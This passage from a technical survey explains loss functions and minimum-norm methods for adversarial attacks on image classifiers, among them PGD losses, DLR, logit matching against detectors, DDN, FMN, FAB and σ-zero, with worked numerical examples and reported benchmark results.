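In exact arithmetic, a sign step would ignore the gradient's small size. But in 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the true class's logit leads the others by about 20, which removes the true class's term from the gradient and distorts its direction. At a lead of a little over 100, the other probabilities also round to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD doesn't move. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses the errors that arise when attacks use cross-entropy.

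Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a single CIFAR-10 model. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on each version at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, so the four versions are equally robust. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the estimate of robustness much more accurate. When they ran AutoAttack on the same model, its cross-entropy attack left 79.7% accuracy, barely below the 81.3% on unaltered images, while its targeted DLR attack left 41.2%.

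A model can have this problem without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers that tell marked from unmarked ballots. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did not bring one model to 0% accuracy even at an ℓ∞ bound of 255/255, despite extensive tuning. A bound that large allows any image, so the failure must come from the attack. Both papers solved the problem by using a loss computed directly from the logits.

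The size of the gradient also matters when an attack's code fails to take the gradient's sign. Tramèr and colleagues found this omission in the tests of one detector, where PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with a margin-based loss. They usually see the two success rates differ by a few percentage points at most. The length of the cross-entropy gradient can be 0.00001 or less where a model is confident and as much as 1 where it is unsure, whereas the length of the margin's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

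### The margin and the difference of logits ratio

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Researchers often call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

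Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. Suppose a model gives four classes the logits 5, 3, 2 and −1, and the first class is the true one.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, −1 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| the same plus 10 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| the same times 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.67 |

All three losses stay the same when the same amount is added to every logit, because they depend only on differences between logits. Only DLR also stays the same when every logit is multiplied by 100. That rescaling makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. It makes the margin loss's gradient 100 times longer but doesn't change its direction, so a sign step stays the same. Croce and Hein point out that a developer could in principle still mask the margin loss's gradient with an extreme enough rescaling.

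An attack can increase the DLR loss for a while without getting closer to an error. Lowering the third logit in the example from 2 to −1 raises the loss from −0.67 to −0.33, but the true class still leads by 2. DLR also needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* dropped the denominator for two-class models, which turns DLR back into the margin loss.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference on the ℓ2 models. For defences with random outputs, cross-entropy beat DLR in all nine tests, by between 0.6 and 5.4 points. Croce and Hein attribute this to cross-entropy continuing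 to lower the model's confidence in the true class, which helps when barely misclassifying the input is not enough.

For some defences, none of the standard losses is the natural choice. One of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied turns each image into a list of features g(x) and picks whichever of K fixed centres, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_K$, is nearest. Its logits are the negative distances to the centres. The largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy had almost no gradient. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then used a loss that matched the classifier's own rule and, for each wrong class t in turn, minimised

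$$\|g(x)-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a bound of 0.031. The gap between AutoAttack's cross-entropy and DLR attacks was widest on a model from the same defence paper.

### When a higher loss is not a better attack

Vanishing gradients make a loss hard to maximise. A separate problem is that the image with the highest loss may still fail as an attack. This can happen when the loss is inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack on the whole defence.

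Cross-entropy is not fully consistent even for a plain classifier, because it can be higher at a point the model classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 (a true-class probability of one half) and 2.30 (one tenth) can occur with either a right or a wrong answer. *SDM* (2026) calls correctly classified points with high loss "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and argues that they weaken PGD.

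Detectors make the problem worse, because the attacker then has two goals. The image must fool the classifier, and the detector must accept it. An obvious approach is to subtract the detector's score d(x) from the margin loss as a penalty. Suppose the detector rejects any image that scores above 1, and the attack can reach three images:

| Image | Margin loss | Detector score | Margin loss minus score | Result |
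|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | success |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | the detector rejects it |
| C | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | the classifier is right |

The combined loss ranks image A, the only successful one, last. Changing the penalty's weight λ does not help, because A scores higher than B only if λ is above 2.27 and higher than C only if λ is below 0.67. An attack that maximises this loss will therefore end at B or C.

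One consistent alternative is to take the worse of the two goals, with τ for the detector's threshold:

$$L(x) = \min\big\{L_{\text{margin}}(x),\; \tau - d(x)\big\}$$

This is positive only when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. It gives 0.1 for A, −1 for B and −0.1 for C. But each step improves only the goal that is currently worse, so the attack may swing back and forth between them.

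A weighted sum gets harder to optimise as terms are added. Another detector's developers combined four terms in their own adaptive attack and put an adjustable weight on only one. Their detector rejected an image if noise changed its class probabilities too much, or if it took too many gradient steps to change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could optimise all four terms at once, so they first ran ordinary PGD to find an image that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then searched the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both tests. They moved towards the original if the image was too far from the decision boundary, and away from the original if noise changed the prediction.

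Still, an inconsistent loss sometimes works, and it can be worth trying a simple one before designing a better one. For a defence in which three networks vote, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and ran PGD with cross-entropy on the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two votes are enough to win, whatever the third network's confidence. But the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031, while the published figure was 13.5% at the much larger bound of 0.1.

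### Targeting each wrong class in turn

A classifier is wrong if at least one other class outscores the true one, so an untargeted attack can be split into separate targeted ones:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t\neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_t-z_y)$$

A single PGD run can target whichever wrong class currently scores highest. A multi-targeted attack instead runs PGD once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The two approaches give the same result if every search finds its true maximum, but the single run can get stuck where the separate runs would not.

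For example, take a classifier with three classes and two pixels, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the pixels and the ℓ∞ bound is 0.1. The true class always has logit 0, and the other two have

$$z_A = -1 + 8\delta_1, \qquad z_B = -1.5 + 20\delta_2$$

From the original image, the margin loss depends only on class A, the closer rival. Its gradient for the second pixel is zero, so PGD changes only the first pixel and stops at $z_A = -0.2$, where the classifier is still right. DLR also fails, because raising $z_B$, the third-highest logit, would shrink the denominator and lower the loss, so the attack changes the second pixel in the direction that lowers $z_B$. A run that targets class B reaches $z_B = 0.5$ and succeeds. Cross-entropy also succeeds here, because its gradient includes both rivals, so PGD changes both pixels.

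Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed this approach in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* and identified conditions that guarantee it finds the best perturbation. With it they reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public models to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10, the lowest figures on those models' leaderboards at the time. It often needed fewer steps than other versions of PGD.

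In Croce and Hein's tests, the targeted version of DLR was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one model it lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one five. On MNIST, the targeted version was the weaker of the two on six of nine models. Croce and Hein had to alter the denominator for the targeted version:

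$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the model classified the input correctly and the target was the class with the third-highest score, so its gradient would be zero.

The number of runs grows with the number of classes. Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet would take 999 runs per image, so evaluators usually target only the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, as AutoAttack does.

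Targeting can also make a loss consistent. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence to survive their attacks. It had a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier chose a class and that class's detector accepted or rejected the image. The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. But only the predicted class's detector matters, so the attack could use its limited perturbation to raise the score of a detector that wasn't used. In a second version, the detectors' scores decided the class. The developers' loss for this version could go up when every score rose equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

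Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class t, raised its logit until it slightly exceeded all the others, and then raised the score of t's detector. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes, taking 100 steps each time. With thresholds that rejected 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in the first version of the defence. A similar loss on the detector scores lowered it from 55% to 37% in the second. Increasing the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts reduced accuracy by only one more point. A much stronger attack of the same kind is therefore unlikely, although another loss might do better.

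### "The Odds are Odd" and logit matching

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples react to noise differently from natural images. It also tried to recover the original class of any image it flagged. For a given image, the detector compares the logits with and without random noise η. Write c for the class that the model predicts and i for any other class. The detector computes

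$$\bar\Delta_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_c(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_c(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if this value exceeds a threshold for any class i. The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, and $s_1$ is the negative of its average lead with noise. Their sum is the amount by which noise shrinks the lead. The thresholds are set so that the detector rejects only a fixed share of natural images.

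Tramèr and colleagues split the formula this way to find out why standard attacks failed against the defence. The numbers below are invented to illustrate their explanation.

| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Loss of lead ($s_1+s_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 25 | 21 | 4 |
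| Logit matching with EOT | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the model misclassifies the image, so it produces an abnormally large lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises large perturbations and stops just past the decision boundary, so its lead is tiny and noise easily returns the image to its original class. Averaging PGD's gradients over the noise with EOT makes the image more robust to noise, which lowers $s_1$. But the loss still rewards a large lead, so $s_2$ stays abnormal. The defence's developers had tried PGD with EOT, but its success rate remained low.

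To get past the detector, an image needs a typical lead and a typical response to noise. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise the distance between the two images' logits:

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This logit-matching loss makes the model give the wrong answer with no more confidence than it has for a natural image. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the published detection rate was 71.4%. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images when it used one source of noise. A version of the detector that combined ten sources took more computation, because it needed thousands of noisy copies of each image. It caught only 10%, because running ten tests creates more chances of a false alarm and so requires looser thresholds.

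Matching the logits of the image without noise controls $s_2$ but not $s_1$, which may explain why the detector still caught some images. When Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to the logit-matching loss, the detector caught none of the adversarial images, though it still flagged some natural ones. EOT had done little to improve the developers' attack because that attack used the wrong loss. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) independently presented a very similar attack.

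The same idea works on features from inside a network. Another of the thirteen defences classified CIFAR-10 images from the features of a standard pre-trained network and rejected any image with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed each image so that its features matched those of a natural image from another class, and the attack succeeded every time. When the features match, any statistic that a detector computes from them also looks normal.

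Earlier research found that it is hard to make an adversarially trained model give one image the logits of an image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect logit matching to fail if someone combines the noise test with such a model. They leave open how well that combination would work and suggest putting $s_2$ directly into the loss. The 0% detection rate applies to a detector on a normally trained classifier.

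### Guided and alternating losses

Multi-targeted attacks take several runs. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried to get much of the same benefit in one. Their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) maximises

$$L = \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2$$

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities. Its gradient gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already moved a long way, so the attack tends to continue in directions that have worked. At the original image this term has no gradient, because nothing has changed yet, and GAMA starts by moving every pixel value up or down by ε at random. The weight λ then falls steadily to zero. This matters for consistency, since a large change in the probabilities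 is not an error in itself.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested GAMA on ten CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps and one run. GAMA reduced accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points more than standard PGD did, and by 0.3 to 1.0 points more than the best of PGD, untargeted Auto-PGD and FAB on each model. FAB, usually the strongest of those three, took about six times as long as GAMA. A multi-targeted attack on five classes was at most 0.4 points stronger than a single GAMA run, and on two models it was slightly weaker. A version of GAMA that targeted the same five classes gave the lowest accuracy on every model.

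GAMA uses probabilities, which can saturate just as cross-entropy can. In an ablation on one adversarially trained model, probabilities worked better than logits, but that model may not have had extreme logits. For a defence like the one with logits near 0 and −200, an evaluator should check for zero gradients before relying on GAMA.

A simpler idea is to change the loss partway through the attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) divided 100 PGD steps equally between two or three losses, starting each stage where the previous one ended. It tested this attack on 25 robust models, with a fixed step size and no restarts. The table shows the average reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the better of the two losses used alone.

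| Losses, in order | CIFAR-10 (15 models) | CIFAR-100 (6 models) | ImageNet (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 1.05 | 0.81 | 2.08 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 1.39 | 1.19 | 2.29 |

The second pair gained more mainly because DLR was a weaker starting point than the margin loss in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the two pairs ended within 0.1 points of each other on every model. Using the margin loss and then DLR gave almost no improvement, probably because the two losses are similar. Adding a third loss to either pair made little difference.

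The two-pixel example suggests why switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss helps. Cross-entropy moves the image towards several wrong classes at once, and the margin loss then concentrates on the one that has come closest. Antoniou and colleagues also measured larger distances between successive points when the loss changed, which is consistent with a wider search.

With GAMA's step-size schedule, the three-loss version beat GAMA on 11 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, but the two were within 0.2 points on all except one. *SDM* also divides its attack into ordered stages and introduces a new loss for them.

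These gains come from models whose gradients were already usable, and they are much smaller than the gains from fixing an unsuitable loss. Targeted runs are still needed. Croce and Hein also tested five of the CIFAR-10 models, and their targeted DLR attack with nine classes lowered accuracy 0.3 to 1.0 points further than the three-loss attack did, using about nine times the computation.

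## Finding the smallest perturbation by changing the norm bound

So far, the attacker has fixed one norm bound and searched for the worst loss within it. To find the smallest successful perturbation, the attacker can keep the same loss and gradient but must adjust the norm bound during the search.

### Why projection alone cannot solve the problem

PGD handles a norm bound easily because a simple formula gives the nearest point inside a ball. The minimum-norm problem has a different constraint:

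$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad m(x+\delta) < 0$$

Here m is the margin. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) points out that no simple projection can enforce this constraint. Projecting an image would mean finding the nearest image that the model gets wrong, which, for the original image, is the same problem the attack is meant to solve. DeepFool has a formula for this projection only because it treats the margin as linear.

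The attacker could also search for the smallest successful bound by bisection, running PGD once at each bound. Halving the range from 0 to 1 ten times locates this bound to within 0.001 and takes 1,000 steps per image if each run has 100 steps. However, if a single run misses an adversarial example at a bound of 0.5, the bisection never tries a bound below 0.5 again and overestimates the smallest one.

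### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner replaced the constraint with a penalty. For an untargeted attack in the ℓ2 norm, they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\{m(x+\delta),\,0\}$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second is positive as long as the model classifies the input correctly. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack optimises variables $w_i$ and sets each pixel to $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no projection.

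The three-pixel classifier, with its margin of 0.25 and gradient length of √5.25 ≈ 2.29, shows how much depends on c. A perturbation of length s in the best direction lowers the margin by 2.29s. Up to the decision boundary, the objective is therefore $s^2 + c(0.25 - 2.29s)$, which is smallest at s = 1.146c. With c = 0.05, the attack stops at a length of 0.057, where the classifier is still right. It reaches the boundary, at a length of 0.109, only if c is at least 0.095. For any linear margin and a boundary at distance d, the smallest sufficient constant is

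$$c_{\min} = \frac{2d}{\|\nabla m\|_2}$$

The right constant therefore depends on how far the image is from the boundary and how steep the margin is. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would divide the right constant by 100 without changing any predictions.

When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best constant ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of more than 65,000. The best constant was often higher for adversarially trained models, as the formula predicts if training has moved the boundary further away.

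In the linear example, any constant c above 0.095 gives the same minimum. In a deep network, the boundary curves, so a large c can lead the attack to a distant part of it. This happens because the first steps follow the direction that lowers the margin fastest, with little weight on distance. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations above 1 were larger.

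They therefore look for the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. For 70% of images, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could find, and for 98% it was within 30%. But each image needs its own binary search, and each value of c needs a complete optimisation. When they compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per attack.

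Cross-entropy makes the problem worse. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example. The margin changes much more evenly between the two, so one constant can work for the whole attack.

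### Decoupled Direction and Norm: a bound that moves at every step

Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty. It is PGD with a rule for changing the bound:

$$\varepsilon^{t+1} = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^{t} & \text{if the current image fools the model}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon^{t} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Changing the bound in this way during the attack is called dynamic norm minimisation. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, while its length depends on the model's prediction. The scale of the loss therefore doesn't affect the bound, and the attack needs no constant to balance the loss against the norm. The attack can also recover from a failure at one bound, because it can lower the bound again later.

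The whole procedure is short:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero and ε to 1.
2. Run the model on the current image, note whether it is wrong, and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy. For a targeted attack, use the target class as the label and reverse the gradient's sign.
3. Scale the gradient to length α and add it to the perturbation.
4. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the model was wrong in step 2, and by 1 + γ if it was right.
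5. Rescale the perturbation to a length of exactly ε, even if it was shorter.
6. Clip the image to valid pixel values, round it to 256 levels if the result has to be an ordinary 8-bit image, and return to step 2.
7. After the last iteration, return the successful image with the smallest norm.

The success test needs no extra computation, because the forward pass for the gradient already gives the prediction. Step 5 differs from ordinary projection, which does not change a perturbation that is already inside the ball.

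On the three-pixel classifier, the true ℓ2 minimum is 0.25/√5.25 ≈ 0.1091. Suppose DDN has already found the right direction and has reached ε = 0.120, with γ = 0.05:

| ε | Margin | Model | Next change to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | −0.025 | wrong | down 5% |
| 0.114 | −0.011 | wrong | down 5% |
| 0.108 | 0.002 | right | up 5% |
| 0.114 | −0.011 | wrong | down 5% |

The bound now alternates between the two sides of the boundary, but it does not repeat exactly. A decrease followed by an increase multiplies it by

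$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2 = 0.9975$$

so the successful values fall slowly: 0.1140, 0.1137, 0.1134 and so on. After 17 such pairs, the bound reaches 0.1093, which is 0.13% above the true minimum. The next pair brings it to 0.1090, where the model is right. The bound then rises to 0.1144 and the slow descent starts again. DDN keeps the 0.1093.

A smaller γ would give finer steps near the boundary but take longer to get there. Even with γ = 0.05, the bound needs more than 40 steps to fall from 1 to 0.109. Rony and colleagues chose 0.05 so that 100 steps could reach the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which is 1/255 in one value. Since they round the image, the bound only has to fall below 1.5/255:

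$$\varepsilon^0(1-\gamma)^{K} < \frac{1.5}{255}$$

With $\varepsilon^0 = 1$ and K = 100 steps, this requires γ to be about 0.05. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

They compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly:

| Attack | Average gradients | Time for 1,000 images | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 21,309 | 35.5 hours | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 |
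| Carlini–Wagner, one constant, up to 100 steps | 48 | 4.8 minutes | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 9.9 minutes | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 99 minutes | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 |
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 41 | not measured | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 |

In under 10 minutes, DDN found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack did in over 35 hours. On MNIST, the full Carlini–Wagner search found slightly smaller perturbations than 1,000 steps of DDN (a mean of 1.396 compared with 1.424), but it needed about 54,000 gradients.

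DeepFool had the lowest median on ImageNet, so DDN was not the best attack by every measure. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels at every iteration. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over Inception's 268,203 input values would change each by about 0.16/255. Rounding would erase those changes, so DDN had to concentrate its perturbation in fewer values.

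DDN is fast enough for adversarial training. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN kept 67.6% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 56.1%. The comparison favours the DDN network because the other was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Fast Minimum-Norm: estimating the bound in four norms

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, also replaces DDN's arbitrary first bound with an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Until the attack has found an adversarial example, it sets

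$$\varepsilon^{t+1} = \|\delta^{t}\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta^{t})}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta^{t})\|_q}$$

The fraction is the distance at which a linear margin would reach zero. Its denominator uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, which gives the most the margin can fall per unit of distance. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The three-pixel gradient has entries of size 2, 1 and 0.5, so the first estimates are 0.25/3.5 ≈ 0.071 in ℓ∞, 0.25/2.29 ≈ 0.109 in ℓ2 and 0.25/2 = 0.125 in ℓ1. All three are exact because this classifier is linear.

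DeepFool uses the same approximation but moves the image by the full estimated distance. In FMN, the estimate only sets the bound, and the image still moves by a step of chosen length. If the estimate is ten times too large, the bound is too loose at first but comes down once the attack succeeds.

After the first success, FMN raises and lowers the bound by a factor, as DDN does, but the factor shrinks during the run:

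$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\Big(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big)$$

If γ starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.0001, the bound moves around the boundary in steps of 5% at first and 0.01% at the end. After each success, FMN also caps the bound at the smallest successful norm so far.

The perturbation step follows the gradient of the margin, scaled to a chosen ℓ2 length whichever norm the attack minimises. Only the projection depends on that norm. The table shows how each projection changes the perturbation (−0.08, 0.04, −0.02).

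| Norm | Bound | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | cut each entry to the bound | (−0.050, 0.040, −0.020) |
| ℓ2 | 0.05 | shrink the whole vector | (−0.044, 0.022, −0.011) |
| ℓ1 | 0.10 | reduce every entry's size by the same amount, stopping at zero | (−0.067, 0.027, −0.007) |
| ℓ0 | 1 | keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero | (−0.080, 0, 0) |

The attack measures its steps in ℓ2 length whichever norm it is minimizing. A step of length 1 spread over thousands of pixels barely changes any one of them, so Pintor and colleagues used initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞, compared with 1 to 10 for the other norms.

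FMN and DDN differ in several other ways:

| | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | margin |
| First bound | fixed in advance | estimated from the margin and its gradient |
| γ | constant | decays |
| Perturbation shorter than ε | stretched to length ε | left alone |
| Starting point | original image | original image or one the model already gets wrong |

Scaling every perturbation to the full bound is harmless in ℓ2, but Pintor and colleagues argue that in other norms, especially those that favour sparse perturbations, it stops the attack from exploring its surroundings. When FMN starts from an image the model misclassifies, it first runs a ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original to get close to the decision boundary.

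Pintor and colleagues tested the attacks on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset and about 1,000 queries per run. The table gives the median distance on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with the same settings for every image. The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB) starts from an image the model gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

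| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 28 | 0.86 | 0.044 |
| FAB | – | 0.77 | 0.038 |
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 0.86 | – |
| DDN | – | 0.66 | – |
| FMN | 11 | 0.67 | 0.034 |

Choosing the best settings for each image separately makes the gaps much smaller. BB and FMN then tie at 8 in ℓ0 and at 0.032 in ℓ∞. Much of FMN's advantage in the table therefore comes from depending less on tuning. FMN was also fast on this network. It came within 10% of its final distance after 22 to 48 queries, depending on the norm, and each query took less time than with BB or FAB in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

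FMN found larger perturbations than DDN in ℓ2 on one MNIST network, and larger ones than BB in ℓ∞ on two when each attack used its best settings for each image. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions near the original images slow FMN's first steps on these networks.

They also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks. FMN's success rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher in five of six comparisons and equal in the sixth. But the ℓ∞ bound was 0.0004, about a tenth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, so the test gives little evidence of which attack would do better on a robust model at 8/255.

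### Following the decision boundary

FAB, whose results with AutoAttack appeared earlier, takes a different route to small perturbations. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary by a plane and moves onto it. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, added a pull towards the original image, because DeepFool can wander further than necessary. If $P$ finds the nearest valid point on the plane, the basic update is

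$$x^{t+1} = (1-a)\,P(x^{t}) + a\,P(x)$$

Both points, and any mixture of them, lie on the approximate boundary. The weight a grows with the current image's distance from the plane, up to a limit of 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 tests. Close to the boundary, the attack relies mostly on the current point, where the approximation is most accurate.

Whenever the image fools the model, FAB moves it 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there. It finishes with a short search along the line to the original to refine the result. Each iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and the basic version needs the gradient of every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. The targeted version avoids this by considering one rival class at a time.

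FAB has no step size. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not change its result, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that large logits cause with cross-entropy.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) separates the two stages more sharply. Its boundary projection attack first reaches the boundary quickly, then reduces the perturbation while moving along it.

### σ-zero: changing as few values as possible

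The ℓ0 norm is the hardest to minimise, because it has no useful gradient. A value counts as one change whether it moves by 0.001 or by 0.9. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum $\hat\ell_0(\delta)$, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack minimises a margin-based loss plus $\hat\ell_0(\delta)/n$. Once the model misclassifies the input, the margin loss is zero and only $\hat\ell_0(\delta)/n$ remains, so the attack alternates between causing an error and shrinking the perturbation. It does not need to search for a constant like Carlini and Wagner's c.

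The approximation alone leaves many tiny changes, each of which still counts in full towards the ℓ0 norm. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets to zero any change smaller than a threshold τ. It raises τ if the current image fools the model and lowers it otherwise. This is dynamic norm minimisation, but σ-zero adjusts τ where DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation.

On the three-pixel image, the first step tries to change the values by −1, +0.5 and −0.25. Clipping limits the first change to −0.5, and the initial threshold of 0.3 removes the third. The classifier now misclassifies the image with two values changed. The attack will then raise the threshold to test whether changing one value is enough. Lowering the first value alone by slightly more than 0.125 would cause the misclassification.

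Cinà and colleagues compared the attacks on 18 networks. The table shows the median number of changed values for some of them, counting the three colour channels of a pixel separately. BB had the advantage of starting from an image the model already misclassified.

| Network | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ1 robustness | 52 | 34 | 32 |
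| ImageNet, ordinary training | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 25 | 14 | 13 |

σ-zero's lead over BB is sometimes small, but BB took over 200 seconds per image on these two ImageNet networks and σ-zero took less than 3. σ-zero also did better than attacks with a fixed ℓ0 budget in 17 of 18 comparisons, even though those attacks ran separately for each budget. The exception was an ℓ1-robust CIFAR-10 network where, at a budget of 50 values, a version of PGD for sparse perturbations succeeded on 84.6% of images and σ-zero on 82.7%.

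### Adapting the success test

The changes that help PGD against a difficult defence apply directly to the perturbation step. The attacker can use BPDA for a rounding layer, average the gradient over a defence's random choices, or change the loss. The attacker can also target each wrong class in turn, and Scionis and colleagues note that the result counts even if the model chooses a class other than the target. Pintor and colleagues argue that FMN should be as easy to adapt as PGD, although they did not tailor it to particular defences in their experiments.

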